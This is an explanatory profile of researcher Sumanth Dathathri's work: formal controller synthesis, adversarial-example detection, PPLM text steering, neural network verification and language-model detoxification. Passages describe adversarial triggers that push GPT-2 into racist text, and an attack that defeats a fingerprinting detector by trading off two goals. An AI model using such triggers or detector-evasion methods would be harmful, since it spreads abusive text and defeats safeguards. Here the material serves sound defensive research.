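# Sumanth Dathathri's career, from a Caltech doctorate and Uber AI Labs to Google DeepMind

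## Who is Sumanth Dathathri, and what was the Caltech doctorate about?

Sumanth Dathathri is a machine learning researcher who has worked on making automated systems reliable, first controllers for robots and vehicles, then neural networks, and then programs that write text. Dathathri is the first author of the 2024 *Nature* paper on SynthID-Text, a watermark that Google adds to the output of its Gemini models as a hidden statistical signal so that software can later recognise the text. Dathathri trained in a different field, the formal verification of control systems, at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech).

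Dathathri's personal homepage lists two degrees from the Indian Institute of Technology Madras and the Caltech doctorate. The dates come from two other pages, both titled *Sumanth Dathathri*. One is on Murray Wiki, which the Caltech research group maintains, and the other is on dblp, a computer science bibliography.

- Before Caltech: B.Tech and M.Tech, IIT Madras.
- 2016: first papers as a doctoral student, on software that builds controllers automatically.
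- 2017: five conference and workshop papers on building and verifying controllers.
- March 2018: a preprint on detecting manipulated images.
- December 2019: with Uber AI Labs, Plug and Play Language Models (PPLM), a method that steers a language model as it writes.
- 2 March 2020: thesis defence, then a post as research scientist at DeepMind in London.
- 2024: the SynthID-Text paper.

Four terms recur in this report. A *specification* is a precise, checkable statement of what a system must or must not do. *Formal verification* means proving mathematically that a system meets its specification for every allowed input, whereas testing covers only the inputs someone tried. *Temporal logic* is a formal language for statements about time, such as "always avoid the wall" or "eventually reach the charger". An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has slightly changed to make a neural network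 get it wrong, such as a picture that still looks like a bird to a person but that the network labels a bus.

Understanding Dathathri's later career requires three more terms. A *language model* is a neural network that generates text one piece at a time, by assigning probabilities to the possible next pieces and choosing one. Each piece is a *token*, which is a word or part of a word. *Sampling* means drawing the next token according to those probabilities.

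### Early work and the thesis

Richard Murray advised Dathathri at Caltech, and Dathathri's first papers built on TuLiP, the Temporal Logic Planning toolbox from Murray's group. TuLiP produces controllers that satisfy specifications written in temporal logic. In 2016 Dathathri, Ioannis Filippidis, Scott Livingston, Necmiye Ozay and Murray described its use for hybrid systems, which mix continuous motion with discrete switching. The same year Dathathri, Livingston, Leonard Reder and Murray connected TuLiP to the Statechart Autocoder of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, a program that turns diagrams of a system's states into code. They aimed to derive flight software directly from formal specifications, and described their work in the paper's subtitle as only "initial progress".

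Dathathri (2020), in *Scalable Synthesis and Verification*, named two obstacles to wider use of such methods. The computations require too much computing power as systems grow, and engineers often have no accurate model of a system's surroundings. Joel Burdick chaired the thesis committee, which also included K. Mani Chandy, Sicun Gao and Murray.

### Building controllers in parallel

In controller synthesis, an engineer writes a specification and an algorithm derives a controller that is correct by construction. Dathathri treated this as a game between two players, the system and its environment (doors, people, other robots). The environment moves, the system responds, and play continues forever. A controller is a winning strategy if it satisfies the specification whatever the environment does.

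For temporal logic in general, the cost of finding such a strategy is doubly exponential in the length of the formula. The thesis therefore uses a fragment with the name generalized reactivity (1), or GR(1), where the cost grows only polynomially with the number of states. Leaving out the starting conditions, a GR(1) specification has this form:

(□ρᵉ ∧ □◇ψᵉ₁ ∧ … ∧ □◇ψᵉₘ) → (□ρᵃ ∧ □◇ψᵃ₁ ∧ … ∧ □◇ψᵃₙ)

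The box means "always" and the diamond "eventually", so the two together mean "again and again, forever". The left side assumes that the environment follows its rules ρᵉ and keeps making each condition ψᵉ true. The right side states what the system must do, which is follow its own rules ρᵃ and keep returning to each of its n goals ψᵃ.

The standard algorithm has to solve for all the goals together, because a route to one goal is useless if the robot then gets stuck there. Dathathri and Murray found in 2017 that the problem can be split into separate games when exactly one state satisfies each goal. The robot must pass through that state, so each game only has to determine whether the robot can force its way from there to the next goal. One more game covers the case in which the robot wins by preventing the environment from meeting the assumptions made about it. With n goals, this gives n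 + 1 independent games, which can be solved on separate processors. When each goal has exactly one such state, the method is sound, meaning that any controller it returns is correct, and complete, meaning that it finds a controller whenever one exists.

An example from the thesis shows how the simple decomposition can fail outside the special case. A robot in a house has two goals, which it must meet again and again: to be in either the living room or the office, and to be in the garage. The example assumes that one door keeps opening, but a second door may stay shut forever, and without it the robot cannot get from the office to the garage. The robot can still meet both goals by shuttling between the living room and the garage and never entering the office. But the simple decomposition requires a route to the garage from *every* state that satisfies the first goal, including the office,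 so it reports that no controller exists.

The more general method, which Dathathri developed with Filippidis and Murray, handles this by sorting states into classes. Two states are *equicontrollable* if the system can force its way from each to the other. If the office and the living room fall into different classes, the algorithm can plan with the living room alone. It builds a small graph whose nodes are groups of classes, draws an arrow wherever the system can force its way from one node to another, and looks for a loop through all the goals. It can compute the strategies for different arrows in parallel.

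The general method is still sound, since every arrow stands for a strategy that works, but it is no longer complete. An arrow requires a strategy that works from every state in its node, so the map can miss a plan that works from only some of them. In Dathathri's counterexample, which has three true-or-false variables, a winning strategy exists, but sorting on one variable leaves the map without a loop. Sorting on two would restore it. An engineer who gets no answer therefore cannot conclude that the task is impossible. The map can also become too large to manage, because k classes for a goal give 2ᵏ − 1 nodes.

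In the experiments on the special case, a robot on a 14-by-14 grid had to stand in certain cells whenever another, uncontrolled robot stood in matching ones. When the games ran in parallel, the running time stayed roughly constant as the number of goals rose. The decomposition also outperformed two existing solvers, gr1c and slugs. Dathathri reports considerable savings for the general method on a 32-core machine, in tasks where two controlled robots had to give way to a third.

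### Simpler constraints that cover the hard ones

Verifying a finished controller often means running a constraint solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of formulas or proves that none exist. The solver checks whether any state obeys the system's equations but violates the specification. If the formulas are too complicated, it may never finish. The second part of the thesis replaces them with simpler formulas, chosen so that every point satisfying the originals provably satisfies the replacements too. The simpler formulas describe a larger region, and if that region contains no violation, neither does the original. A violation found in the larger region may lie outside the original one, so it needs checking.

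The first application was to lookup tables, which are common in car and aircraft software. Nikos Aréchiga, Dathathri, Gao and others tested the idea on a published cruise-control benchmark from Toyota's InfoTechnology Center, whose three tables allow 77,409,024 combinations of values. The method fits a simple function to each table, then shifts one copy up and another down until a solver proves that the whole table lies between them. The solver z3 had not solved the original problem after 48 hours. With these bounds, it took 1 minute 50 seconds to find a real violation, in which two cars start about three centimetres apart and the rear one closes at four metres per second. The team also timed a successful proof at 30 seconds, but only after relaxing the specification so far that no real car could use it.

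Dathathri, Aréchiga, Gao and Murray then extended this to nonlinear constraints in general. They divided a large problem into small groups of constraints, sampled points that satisfied or violated each group, and trained a classifier to separate them. To cover a region, the classifier had to include every satisfying sample, even if it also included some violating ones. They then used a solver to check the cover against all points and added any counterexample to the training data.

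On a set of chip-design problems, abstraction cut the solver dReal's average solving time from 1,789 milliseconds to 133, counting only the problems on which the abstraction procedure finished. Abstraction led to a solution in 20 cases, while dReal alone solved 28. On another family of problems, the learned constraints slowed dReal down once the number of variables grew.

The test on driving data dealt with the missing model of the surroundings. In it, an autonomous car has to change lanes in front of a car with a human driver. If the verifier allows that driver to do anything, verification fails, since the driver can always accelerate and block the gap. Yuxiao Chen, Dathathri, Tung Phan-Minh and Murray instead learned a limit on the driver's acceleration. Examples of what people do came from a database covering more than 50 million miles of ordinary driving, and examples of behaviour that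 would ruin the manoeuvre came from a falsifier, a program that searches for ways to break a specification. A classifier drew the boundary between the two, and the falsifier searched again within the new limit.

After four rounds, the falsifier found no failure. As a control, the researchers removed collision avoidance from the controller, and the falsifier then found a crash. Dathathri describes the result as verification "with high probability", which is weaker than a proof. The probability bound assumes that future drivers behave like those in the data. The falsifier also samples randomly, so finding no crash is evidence, but not proof, that none exists.

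### Which inputs lead a neural network to an output

In the third part, Dathathri turned to neural networks. The task is to describe all the inputs for which a trained network produces a chosen output, a set called the pre-image. An exact description can need exponentially many pieces, so Dathathri, Gao and Murray looked for a short formula for a set that provably either contains the pre-image or lies inside it.

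They used a theorem that the logician William Craig published in 1957. If two formulas A and B cannot both be true, there is a third formula I, the interpolant, such that A implies I, I contradicts B, and I uses only variables that A and B share. Here A describes the inputs to one layer of the network that lead to the chosen output, and B lists sampled inputs that lead to other outputs. The interpolant must include everything in A and exclude every sample in B, which keeps it from being too broad to be useful. The algorithm works backwards from the last layer to the input. It handles one layer at a time to keep each proof small, because the computation required can grow exponentially with the number of nodes in a proof.

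The clearest result is for cart-pole, a standard exercise in which a cart moves left or right to keep a pole upright. A network with two hidden layers had the perfect score of 200. The method covered the action "left" with two inequalities, of which at least one must hold:

−0.335x − 0.06ẋ + 0.918θ + 0.202θ̇ ≤ −0.665

−0.110x + 0.156ẋ + 0.950θ + 0.245θ̇ ≤ −0.015

Here x is the cart's position, θ is the pole's angle, and the dots mark their speeds. The angle has by far the largest weight, so the cart tends to go left when the pole leans left, as one would expect. When Dathathri and colleagues removed the network and controlled the cart with these inequalities alone, the score was still 200.

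A separate test used a small network that sorts points into quadrants. For 49 of 50 points, the formulas determined whether a bounded change to the input could change the network's answer. Run time grew almost linearly with the number of layers but exponentially with their width, so the method in that form suited small networks. The other half of the chapter, on training networks to meet temporal specifications, came from work at DeepMind.

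### The 2018 detector for adversarial examples

Alongside the thesis work, Dathathri worked with Stephan Zheng, Yisong Yue and Murray on a defence against adversarial examples. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples via Neural Fingerprinting* (March 2018), they proposed training secret responses into an image classifier and checking for them later. Dathathri and Zheng contributed equally to the work.

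The defender picks N small random changes to an image, Δxᵢ, and decides for each class j how the network's scores should shift in response, Δyᵢⱼ. An extra term in training teaches the network to respond in this way around real images. For a new image x the detector computes, for each class,

Dⱼ(x) = (1/N) Σᵢ ‖φ(x + Δxᵢ) − φ(x) − Δyᵢⱼ‖

where φ stands for the network's scores, scaled to a fixed length. If the mismatch Dⱼ is below a threshold for at least one class, the image passes as real. Otherwise the detector flags it. The hope is that the trained responses carry over to new real images but not to manipulated ones.

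The detector scored 98 to 100% AUC-ROC against known attacks. AUC-ROC is the probability that a detector rates a random adversarial image as more suspicious than a random clean one, so guessing scores 50%. The March 2018 version of the paper also claimed robustness against an attacker who knows the fingerprints, with a score of 98.79% against one such attack.

The same team refuted that claim. In a later revision, *Detecting Adversarial Examples using Neural Fingerprinting*, they explain that earlier attacks had failed because an attacker must fool the classifier and match the fingerprints at the same time, and progress on one kept undoing progress on the other. They built an attack that balances the two goals, which cut the AUC-ROC to about 0.5, the level of chance. Successful adversarial examples had existed from the start, but the original test measured only how hard it was for existing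 attacks to find them through optimisation.

The defence did better in the team's own tests when the fingerprints were secret. The AUC-ROC stayed at 100% against an attacker who had the network's weights and knew how the defender draws fingerprints at random, but not which ones had been drawn. It was 99.85% when the attacker also knew the exact shifts Δyᵢⱼ, although these tests used only 100 images. Another attacker knew how the fingerprints are drawn but lacked the weights, and so practised on substitute networks. The AUC-ROC then fell to 94.7% on the images that still fooled the original network. Later work gives general reasons for caution about detectors of this kind. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that anyone with a robust detector could, given enough computation, turn it into a classifier robust to changes half as large.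 The claimed results for 12 of 14 published detectors would imply a classifier far beyond the state of the art, which makes those claims hard to believe. *Neural Fingerprints for Adversarial Attack Detection* (2024), which describes a different method despite the similar name, points out that an attacker can add any fixed detector to the attack's objective. Dathathri and colleagues had attacked their own detector this way.

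### What Dathathri led, and the mentors

The adversarial-example paper is not among the seven that Dathathri lists as contributions to the thesis. Dathathri reports leading the formulation of the project, the method, all experiments and the writing for five of the seven: the two papers on parallel synthesis, the one on learned constraints, the one on interpolants, and the DeepMind paper on temporal specifications. For the cruise-control and lane-change papers, Dathathri reports only having "participated". The order of authors fits Dathathri's own account. Dathathri is listed first on the five papers, and Aréchiga and Chen are each listed first on one of the other two.

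In the acknowledgments, Dathathri thanks Murray for supporting independent research interests, including time away from Caltech. Burdick mentored Dathathri in the early years and provided office space alongside his own group. Dathathri names Gao, Aréchiga and Yue as both collaborators and mentors, and Livingston as the colleague who taught Dathathri a great deal about research. Two more mentors, from outside the thesis committee, had links to Dathathri's later career. Krishnamurthy Dvijotham co-authored the DeepMind paper, and Jason Yosinski co-authored PPLM.

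## What did Dathathri do with Uber AI Labs, and how does PPLM work?

Dathathri interned at Uber AI Labs in the summer of 2019, working on PPLM, a method that steers a language model towards a topic or tone without changing the model itself. *Plug and Play Language Models* (Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues, 2019) mentions the internship in a footnote, and *Controlling Text Generation with Plug and Play Language Models* (2019), an Uber blog post by five of the paper's authors, gives the season. Neither includes the exact months or a supervisor's name. Rosanne Liu and Jason Yosinski oversaw the project, and Dathathri calls Yosinski "the most amazing mentor and collaborator" in the thesis, so one or both of them probably supervised the internship.

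According to the paper's footnotes, Dathathri, Liu and Yosinski conceived the method and led the writing. Dathathri also led the project, implemented the method, and set up and ran all the modelling experiments. Andrea Madotto, a doctoral student at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and an Uber intern that same summer, helped with training data, automated evaluation and experiments. Liu, a founding member of Uber AI, ran the preliminary experiments and worked on combining several controls at once. Liu and Janice Lan built the human evaluation. Piero Molino, another founding member, led the move to a newer software library, Jane Hung generated stories with the method, and Eric Frank helped with the tests on toxic language.

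PPLM adapts to text an earlier method called Plug & Play Generative Networks, which steers an image generator with a separate classifier. Yosinski, who was on the founding team of Uber AI Labs from 2016, had worked on that method, and his CV lists the 2017 paper that introduced it.

The team posted *Plug and Play Language Models* as a preprint on 4 December 2019 and last revised it on 3 March 2020, the day after Dathathri's thesis defence. Dathathri and colleagues presented it as a poster at the 2020 International Conference on Learning Representations. Dathathri did not include the paper in the thesis.

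### The problem in 2019

By 2019, models such as OpenAI's GPT-2 wrote fluently, but users had little control over the direction of the text. Given the opening "The food is awful", GPT-2 continued with complaints about rude staff. To get a cheerful continuation of the same opening, users usually had to change the model.

One way to control an attribute of generated text was fine-tuning, or training an existing model further, which had to be repeated for each new attribute. Another was to train a model from scratch on texts with labels in front of them. Salesforce had done this with CTRL, which had 1.6 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and about 50 labels that Salesforce had to fix in advance. Uber cites a cost of $61,000 to train a single model of that class. A cheaper method, weighted decoding, left the model unchanged and directly raised the probabilities of the desired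 words, but the text often became less fluent and coherent.

### How PPLM steers the text

PPLM rests on Bayes' rule:

p(x|a) ∝ p(x) p(a|x)

Here x is a text and a is an attribute, such as "positive" or "about politics". The language model gives p(x), the probability of the text. A second, much smaller *attribute model* gives p(a|x), the probability that the text has the attribute. Their product is proportional to p(x|a), the probability of the text among all texts with that attribute, which is the distribution the user wants to sample from. The attribute model can be small because recognising a positive sentence is easier than writing one.

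The rule can score a finished text, but it offers no fast way to write one. A program could keep generating texts until one happened to be about politics, but that might take exponentially long. PPLM instead adjusts the language model's internal state before every token:

1. The language model processes the text so far. At each layer it stores numbers for every token, known as keys and values, and these are all it carries forward from the past. Together they form the history H.
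2. The attribute model scores how well the text fits the attribute.
3. PPLM computes the gradient of that score, which is the direction in which small changes to H raise the score fastest, and shifts H a little that way. It repeats this three to ten times.
4. The language model computes new probabilities from the shifted history, and PPLM draws the next token.

Each shift in the third step follows the formula

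ΔH ← ΔH + α ∇log p(a|H + ΔH) / ‖∇log p(a|H + ΔH)‖^γ

where ΔH is the total shift so far, γ controls how the method scales the gradient, and α is the step size. A user can treat α as a knob: at zero the original model returns, and higher values steer harder. The model's parameters never change.

Dathathri and colleagues used two kinds of attribute model. The simpler one is a list of words, such as "planet", "galaxy" and "orbit" for the topic of space. Its score is the logarithm of the total probability that the language model assigns to the listed words as the next token, so it needs no training. The other is a single-layer classifier whose input is the average of the language model's internal representations. The team trained the sentiment classifier, which had about 1,000 parameters per class, on film reviews, but also used it on openings about other subjects, such as potatoes and lakes.

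The classifier has to score a text that includes the next token, but drawing a token is an all-or-nothing choice, and no useful gradient passes through it. The team instead fed in an average of all possible tokens, weighted by their probabilities, which gives a biased estimate but has a gradient. According to the footnotes, Dathathri engineered this step.

Steering by the attribute score alone would ruin the text. Uber gives "great great great great great" as an example of what results when a program maximises positivity and nothing else. The paper's authors compare such text to adversarial examples, the subject of Dathathri's 2018 work, since it satisfies a classifier without being what a person would want. PPLM has two measures against this. The first is a penalty on ΔH that grows as the steered probabilities move away from the original ones (the measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler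 divergence). The second blends the two sets of probabilities just before sampling. If p is the original probability of a token and p̃ the steered one, PPLM samples in proportion to

p̃^g × p^(1−g)

with g usually between 0.8 and 0.95.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. The text so far is "The soup was", the user wants a positive tone, and only three tokens can come next.

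| Next token | Language model, p(x) | Attribute model, p(a\|x) | Product | Rescaled to 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cold | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 20% |
| plain | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 24% |
| delicious | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.14 | 56% |

By Bayes' rule, "delicious" should rise from 20% to 56%. Weighted decoding for sentiment performs this multiplication directly, while PPLM shifts the history until the language model's own probabilities move in the same direction. If the shift produced exactly the probabilities in the last column, blending with g = 0.9 would then move them slightly back towards the original model's, to about 23% for "cold", 25% for "plain" and 52% for "delicious".

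Shifting the history has an advantage over multiplying because it also makes related words more likely. In one passage that the team steered towards science, "question" and "philosophers" appeared before "laws", the first word from the list. PPLM changes the probabilities themselves, whereas a watermark such as SynthID-Text changes only how a program samples from them.

### What the human raters found

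The team tested PPLM on the 345-million-parameter version of GPT-2, using seven topics (science, the military, law, computers, space, politics and religion) and two sentiments. Nine paid annotators compared passages in pairs without knowing which method produced them, and rated each passage's fluency from 1 to 5. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. To separate the effects, the team compared plain GPT-2 with three variants. "Reranked" means the program wrote ten candidates, discarded repetitive ones and kept those with the best attribute scores.

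| Version | On topic | Fluency, topics | Correct sentiment | Fluency, sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GPT-2 | 11.1% | 3.60 | 19.3% | 3.54 |
| Reranked only | 15.8% | 3.68 | 41.5% | 3.65 |
| Steered only | 46.9% | 3.39 | 39.6% | 2.79 |
| Steered and reranked | 51.7% | 3.52 | 73.7% | 3.29 |

Steering produced most of the gain in topic control, because plain GPT-2 seldom wrote about the chosen topic by chance and reranking therefore had few on-topic samples to select from. GPT-2 often writes negative sentences unprompted, so for sentiment, reranking alone did slightly better than steering alone, and the text was far more fluent. The two methods worked best together, though some fluency was still lost. Success also varied by topic, from 27.2% for the military to 69.4% for politics.

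PPLM compared well with rival methods, though some of the samples were small. Against CTRL, a model more than four times as large, it scored 56.0% to 50.0% on topics, with almost equal fluency. CTRL led on sentiment, 76.7% to 70.0%, but this was a difference of only two passages, since each method had 30. PPLM beat weighted decoding more clearly, 47.8% to 35.7% on topics and 61.1% to 18.9% on sentiment.

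PPLM's widest lead was over a GPT-2 model that OpenAI researchers had fine-tuned on human ratings to write positively. Annotators judged 84.4% of PPLM's passages positive and only 13.3% of the fine-tuned model's (the paper's supplement gives 26.7%, without explanation), but an automatic classifier rated 77.8% of the fine-tuned model's passages positive. Annotators were choosing between two passages, so they could pass over a mildly positive one for a gushing one, and their figure may understate how positive the fine-tuned model was.

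### The test on toxic language

PPLM can also steer text away from an attribute by following the gradient in reverse. The team trained a classifier on a public set of toxic comments and tested PPLM with ten *adversarial triggers*, strings of near-nonsense that make GPT-2 produce racist text. They generated the triggers with code that other researchers had released. Four volunteers labelled the results. PPLM reduced the number of toxic passages from 318 of 500 (63.6%) to 23 of 500 (4.6%).

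The evidence for ordinary prompts is much weaker. When the prompt was only the name of an ethnic or religious group, toxic passages fell from 15 to 10 out of 150, and for one of the three groups they rose from four to five. None of these differences was statistically significant. So the experiment shows that PPLM can counter an attack on GPT-2, but gives little evidence that it makes everyday use safer, a question DeepMind later returned to. Dathathri and his coauthors also acknowledged that nearly the same mechanism could make a model more toxic.

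The press focused on the stronger result. In *Uber's PPLM language model can change the topic and sentiment*, VentureBeat reported the fall from 63.6% to 4.6% and wrote that PPLM steered text "without sacrificing fluency". That is fair for topics but too generous for sentiment. Dathathri's personal homepage also links to coverage in *MIT Technology Review*. Uber released the code and, with the software company Hugging Face, an online demo with a dozen attribute models.

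### The costs of steering

Strong steering makes text repetitive. The team generated passages from the opening "The potato" with the topic of science and gradually raised the step size. At 0.01, the passage discussed research on potatoes and health. At 0.05, it repeated the word "experiment" over and over. Some passages already failed at 0.03, although stopping the shifts after the first 20 tokens helped. Combining many controls also made text less coherent. One passage steered towards winter, politics, kitchens and a positive tone began with Vladimir Putin signing a law on oil companies and then praised frozen food.

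PPLM's slowness was the more serious obstacle to practical use, since it has to run the model forwards and backwards several times for every token. That may be acceptable for generating a story overnight, but not for a chatbot that has to reply quickly.

*Plug-and-Play Conversational Models* addressed this problem. Madotto, Etsuko Ishii, Zhaojiang Lin and Dathathri contributed equally, and Pascale Fung was the fifth author. All except Dathathri were at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. Dathathri did the work mainly at Caltech but had moved to DeepMind by the time the paper came out in October 2020. The authors thank Yosinski, who had by then left Uber, for helpful discussion.

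They solved this by doing the slow part once, in advance. They used PPLM to steer DialoGPT, a conversational model trained on 147 million Reddit dialogues, and collected its replies in six styles and topics, including positive, negative and sport. They then trained an *adapter* for each style or topic on the corresponding replies. An adapter is a set of small modules, one after each layer of the model, trained to adjust that layer's output. Each adapter added less than 1.5% to the number of parameters, and DialoGPT's own parameters did not change.

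On one graphics card, PPLM took 148.5 seconds per token and the adapters took 0.123 seconds. A ten-token reply would take almost 25 minutes with PPLM and just over a second with an adapter. The adapters, which were trained on PPLM's replies, also followed the requested style better than PPLM did. When the goal was a reply about sport, an automatic classifier counted 28% of plain DialoGPT's replies as successes, compared with 59% of PPLM's and 83% of the adapters'. Human raters also preferred the adapters for style, and their ratings showed no significant difference between the methods in how human the replies sounded.

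The adapters are less flexible than PPLM. A PPLM user can write a new word list and try it at once, but a new adapter must first be trained on its own set of PPLM replies. The adapters' vocabulary was also narrower, with negative replies relying heavily on "horrible", "terrible" and "worst". Madotto and colleagues observed that such words did not always suit the conversation, which made some replies less fluent.

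### PPLM's place among later methods

Other researchers found ways to steer a model from outside without PPLM's gradients. *Harnessing the Plug-and-Play Controller by Prompting* (2024) credits PPLM with helping to open this line of work and also describes GeDi, which trains small language models on particular kinds of text and uses the contrast between them to guide a large one. DExperts, a 2021 method from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, similarly uses one small model of desirable text and one of undesirable text to steer a larger model such as GPT-3, GeekWire reported. Both methods combine the models' next-token probabilities, so neither needs the repeated backward passes that made PPLM slow.

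## What did Dathathri work on at DeepMind before watermarking?

After defending a doctoral thesis in March 2020, Dathathri moved to DeepMind in London by October, when new papers listed DeepMind as the employer. One of these papers, *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification* (Mankowitz, Calian et al., 2020), which Dathathri co-wrote with seven others, presents a way to train controllers that keep to their constraints even when wear or faulty sensors change the machine. The method was tested in simulation.

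Over the next three years Dathathri worked first on proofs about neural networks and then on harmful text from language models. Dathathri regularly wrote papers with Krishnamurthy Dvijotham on verification, with Johannes Welbl and Po-Sen Huang on language models, and with Jonathan Uesato on both. All four had already worked with Dathathri on *Scalable Neural Learning for Verifiable Consistency with Temporal Specifications*, which is part of the doctoral thesis.

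Dathathri was still a doctoral student and spent time away from Caltech, so the project probably came out of an internship, but Dathathri calls it only "work at DeepMind". Dathathri's homepage lists the paper as a preprint.

### Training a network so that it is easy to verify

The project used *bound propagation*, which replaces each number in a network with a range. Suppose a neuron computes 2a − b, where a lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.1 and 0.3. Its output must then lie between 0.5 and 1.1. For a whole layer with weights W and constants c, inputs between l and u give outputs between

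W⁺l + W⁻u + c and W⁺u + W⁻l + c

where W⁺ contains only the positive weights and W⁻ only the negative ones. Repeating this layer by layer gives limits on the network's output for every allowed input at once, at roughly the cost of running the network twice.

The limits are valid but often too wide to be useful, because the method ignores how the numbers depend on each other. If two neurons always output the same value, a, their difference is always zero, but bound propagation can only place it between −0.2 and 0.2. These errors build up over many layers. Earlier researchers had therefore trained image classifiers to keep the ranges narrow, and Dathathri and the DeepMind team extended this to networks that produce sequences and to specifications in temporal logic.

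They gave each specification a score that is zero or higher when the specification holds. "Always" takes the lowest score over time and "eventually" takes the highest. From the ranges they computed ω, a lower bound on the score over all allowed inputs, so ω ≥ 0 proves the specification. Training then minimised

L − λ min(ω, τ)

where L is the ordinary training loss, λ sets the weight of the specification, and τ caps the reward for exceeding it. In a sequence, each output becomes part of the next input, so the ranges have to pass from step to step. As in PPLM, choosing the next word gives no useful gradient, so the team used a smooth approximation during training.

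One of the three tasks was to stop a small language model, trained on Shakespeare, from writing the same common word twice in a row. The specification covered ten generated tokens after any of 25,779,600 openings, such as "Our lord yielded and their king left". The team compared three kinds of training. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts real text, so a lower score is better.

| Training | Perplexity | Openings that led to a repeat | Runs of the network needed to check |
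|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 153.63 | 17.9 million | 25.8 million |
| Penalty for repeats on sampled openings | 174.89 | 0 | 25.8 million |
| Verified | 228.91 | 0 | about 2 |

Verified training cut the time for a complete check from over 50 minutes to under 0.4 seconds, but it made the model much worse at predicting text. The penalty on sampled openings also removed every repeat and harmed the model's predictions less. Verified training is therefore most useful when there are too many inputs to check one by one.

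*GradSTL* (2025) also turns signal temporal logic, the kind Dathathri's team used, into a score for training networks, and aims to make the handling of the logic rigorous.

### Certifying ordinary networks

The next project dropped the requirement for special training, because many networks come from training pipelines that are hard to change. In *Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming* (2020), Dathathri, Dvijotham and colleagues set out to certify image classifiers without retraining them. The first five authors (Dathathri, Dvijotham, Alexey Kurakin, Aditi Raghunathan and Uesato) contributed equally and are listed alphabetically, so the order does not show who led the work.

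Certifying a classifier on an image means proving that no change within a set limit per pixel can alter its classification. *Verified accuracy* is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which such a proof succeeds. An attack can show that a network is fragile, but a failed attack does not prove that it is robust. A better attack may still succeed, as one did against Dathathri's 2018 detector.

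For each wrong label, the verifier looks for the largest possible value of

φ = (score of the wrong label) − (score of the right label)

If φ stays below zero for every wrong label, the image is safe. Finding the exact maximum can take exponential time, so verifiers compute an upper limit on it instead. The common method, linear programming, is fast but gives loose limits on networks without special training. *Semidefinite programming* gives tighter ones because it also takes into account how pairs of neurons vary together. It can describe a standard neuron, which outputs y = max(z, 0) for an input z, by three conditions:

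y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y(y − z) ≤ 0

The first two make y at least as large as both 0 and z, and the third forces it to equal one of them.

Earlier solvers for this method ran out of memory. They used a matrix with an entry for every pair of neurons, and their memory use grew with the square of the number of entries, or the fourth power of the number of neurons. A network with 10,000 neurons would have needed about 10 petabytes.

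Dathathri and colleagues avoided this in two steps. First, they solved the *dual* problem, which gives each condition a multiplier that penalizes breaking it. Any set of non-negative multipliers gives a valid upper limit on φ, so the solver can stop once the limit falls below zero, even if it hasn't found the best set. Second, they never stored the matrix. The solver needs the matrix's smallest eigenvalue, which the Lanczos algorithm can estimate from products of the matrix with vectors. The team computed those products by running the network forwards and backwards, so memory use grew only in proportion to the number of neurons. Because Lanczos is approximate, they calculated the eigenvalue exactly for the final certificate.

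They tested the method on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They limited changes to a tenth of the brightness range for MNIST and 2/255 of it for CIFAR-10.

| Network | Accuracy under attack | Verified, linear programming | Verified, new solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.2% | 0.4% | 87.8% |
| CIFAR-10, smaller network | 53.0% | 5.8% | 39.6% |
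| CIFAR-10, larger network | 64.0% | 2.2% | 32.8% |

The true figure for each network lies between its accuracy under attack and its verified accuracy. The new solver left a gap of only 7 percentage points for MNIST, but 31 points for the larger CIFAR-10 network. The gap widened further with network size in early experiments, so the main obstacle was now loose limits rather than memory. The solver was also slow, taking up to three hours on a graphics card for a single problem. The larger network had only about two million parameters, compared with 345 million in the GPT-2 model that Dathathri had steered with PPLM.

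In the thesis, Dathathri had named probabilistic guarantees as a next step. Berrada, Dathathri and colleagues (2021), in *Make Sure You're Unsure*, studied such guarantees for networks whose inputs or internal weights are partly random. They replaced the multipliers, which are fixed numbers, with functions of the network's internal values. For one such network on MNIST, this raised verified accuracy from 60.2% to 74.6%. In a second test, which measured whether a network could still recognise images as unfamiliar after small changes to them, the guaranteed AUC rose from 0% to 29%. That is a clear gain over earlier methods, but the guarantee was still too weak to rely on, since guessing scores 50%. Leonard Berrada, Dathathri and Dvijotham contributed equally.

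Giammarino, Qureshi and Jagannathan (2026) write that deep neural networks, which now control many robots, are still challenging to verify with traditional formal methods.

### Reducing toxic text, and what it costs

In 2021 Dathathri returned to language models to study whether methods like PPLM make ordinary output safer, a question the PPLM experiments had left open. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021) compared three ways to make a model less toxic, using a DeepMind model with 1.4 billion parameters. Dathathri was one of six equal contributors, along with Welbl, Amelia Glaese, Uesato, John Mellor and Huang.

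The first method removed toxic documents from the training data using the Perspective API, a classifier from Google's Jigsaw unit. It estimates how likely a text is to be toxic, meaning rude or disrespectful enough to make someone leave a discussion. The strictest filter kept 22% of the documents. The second method filtered the output. The model generated up to four continuations, and a separate classifier picked an acceptable one. The third method used PPLM to steer the model away from toxic text.

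The model continued each prompt 25 times. The table shows the share of prompts with at least one continuation that the Perspective API rated as probably toxic.

| Method | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 44% |
| Strictest training filter | 41% | 17% |
| Output filter | 31% | 5% |
| PPLM | 76% | 25% |
| All three | 8% | 1% |

PPLM helped, but less than the much simpler output filter. It had done better on GPT-2, where other researchers found that it cut toxicity on toxic prompts from 88% to 49%. Because PPLM needs so much computation, the team tested it on 10,000 prompts instead of 100,000.

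Human raters confirmed that all these methods reduced toxicity, but after strong detoxification, they found that most of the passages the classifier still rated as very likely toxic were harmless. The word "gay" appeared in 30.2% of the flagged passages from the most strictly filtered model. Lowering the score further might therefore remove mostly harmless text.

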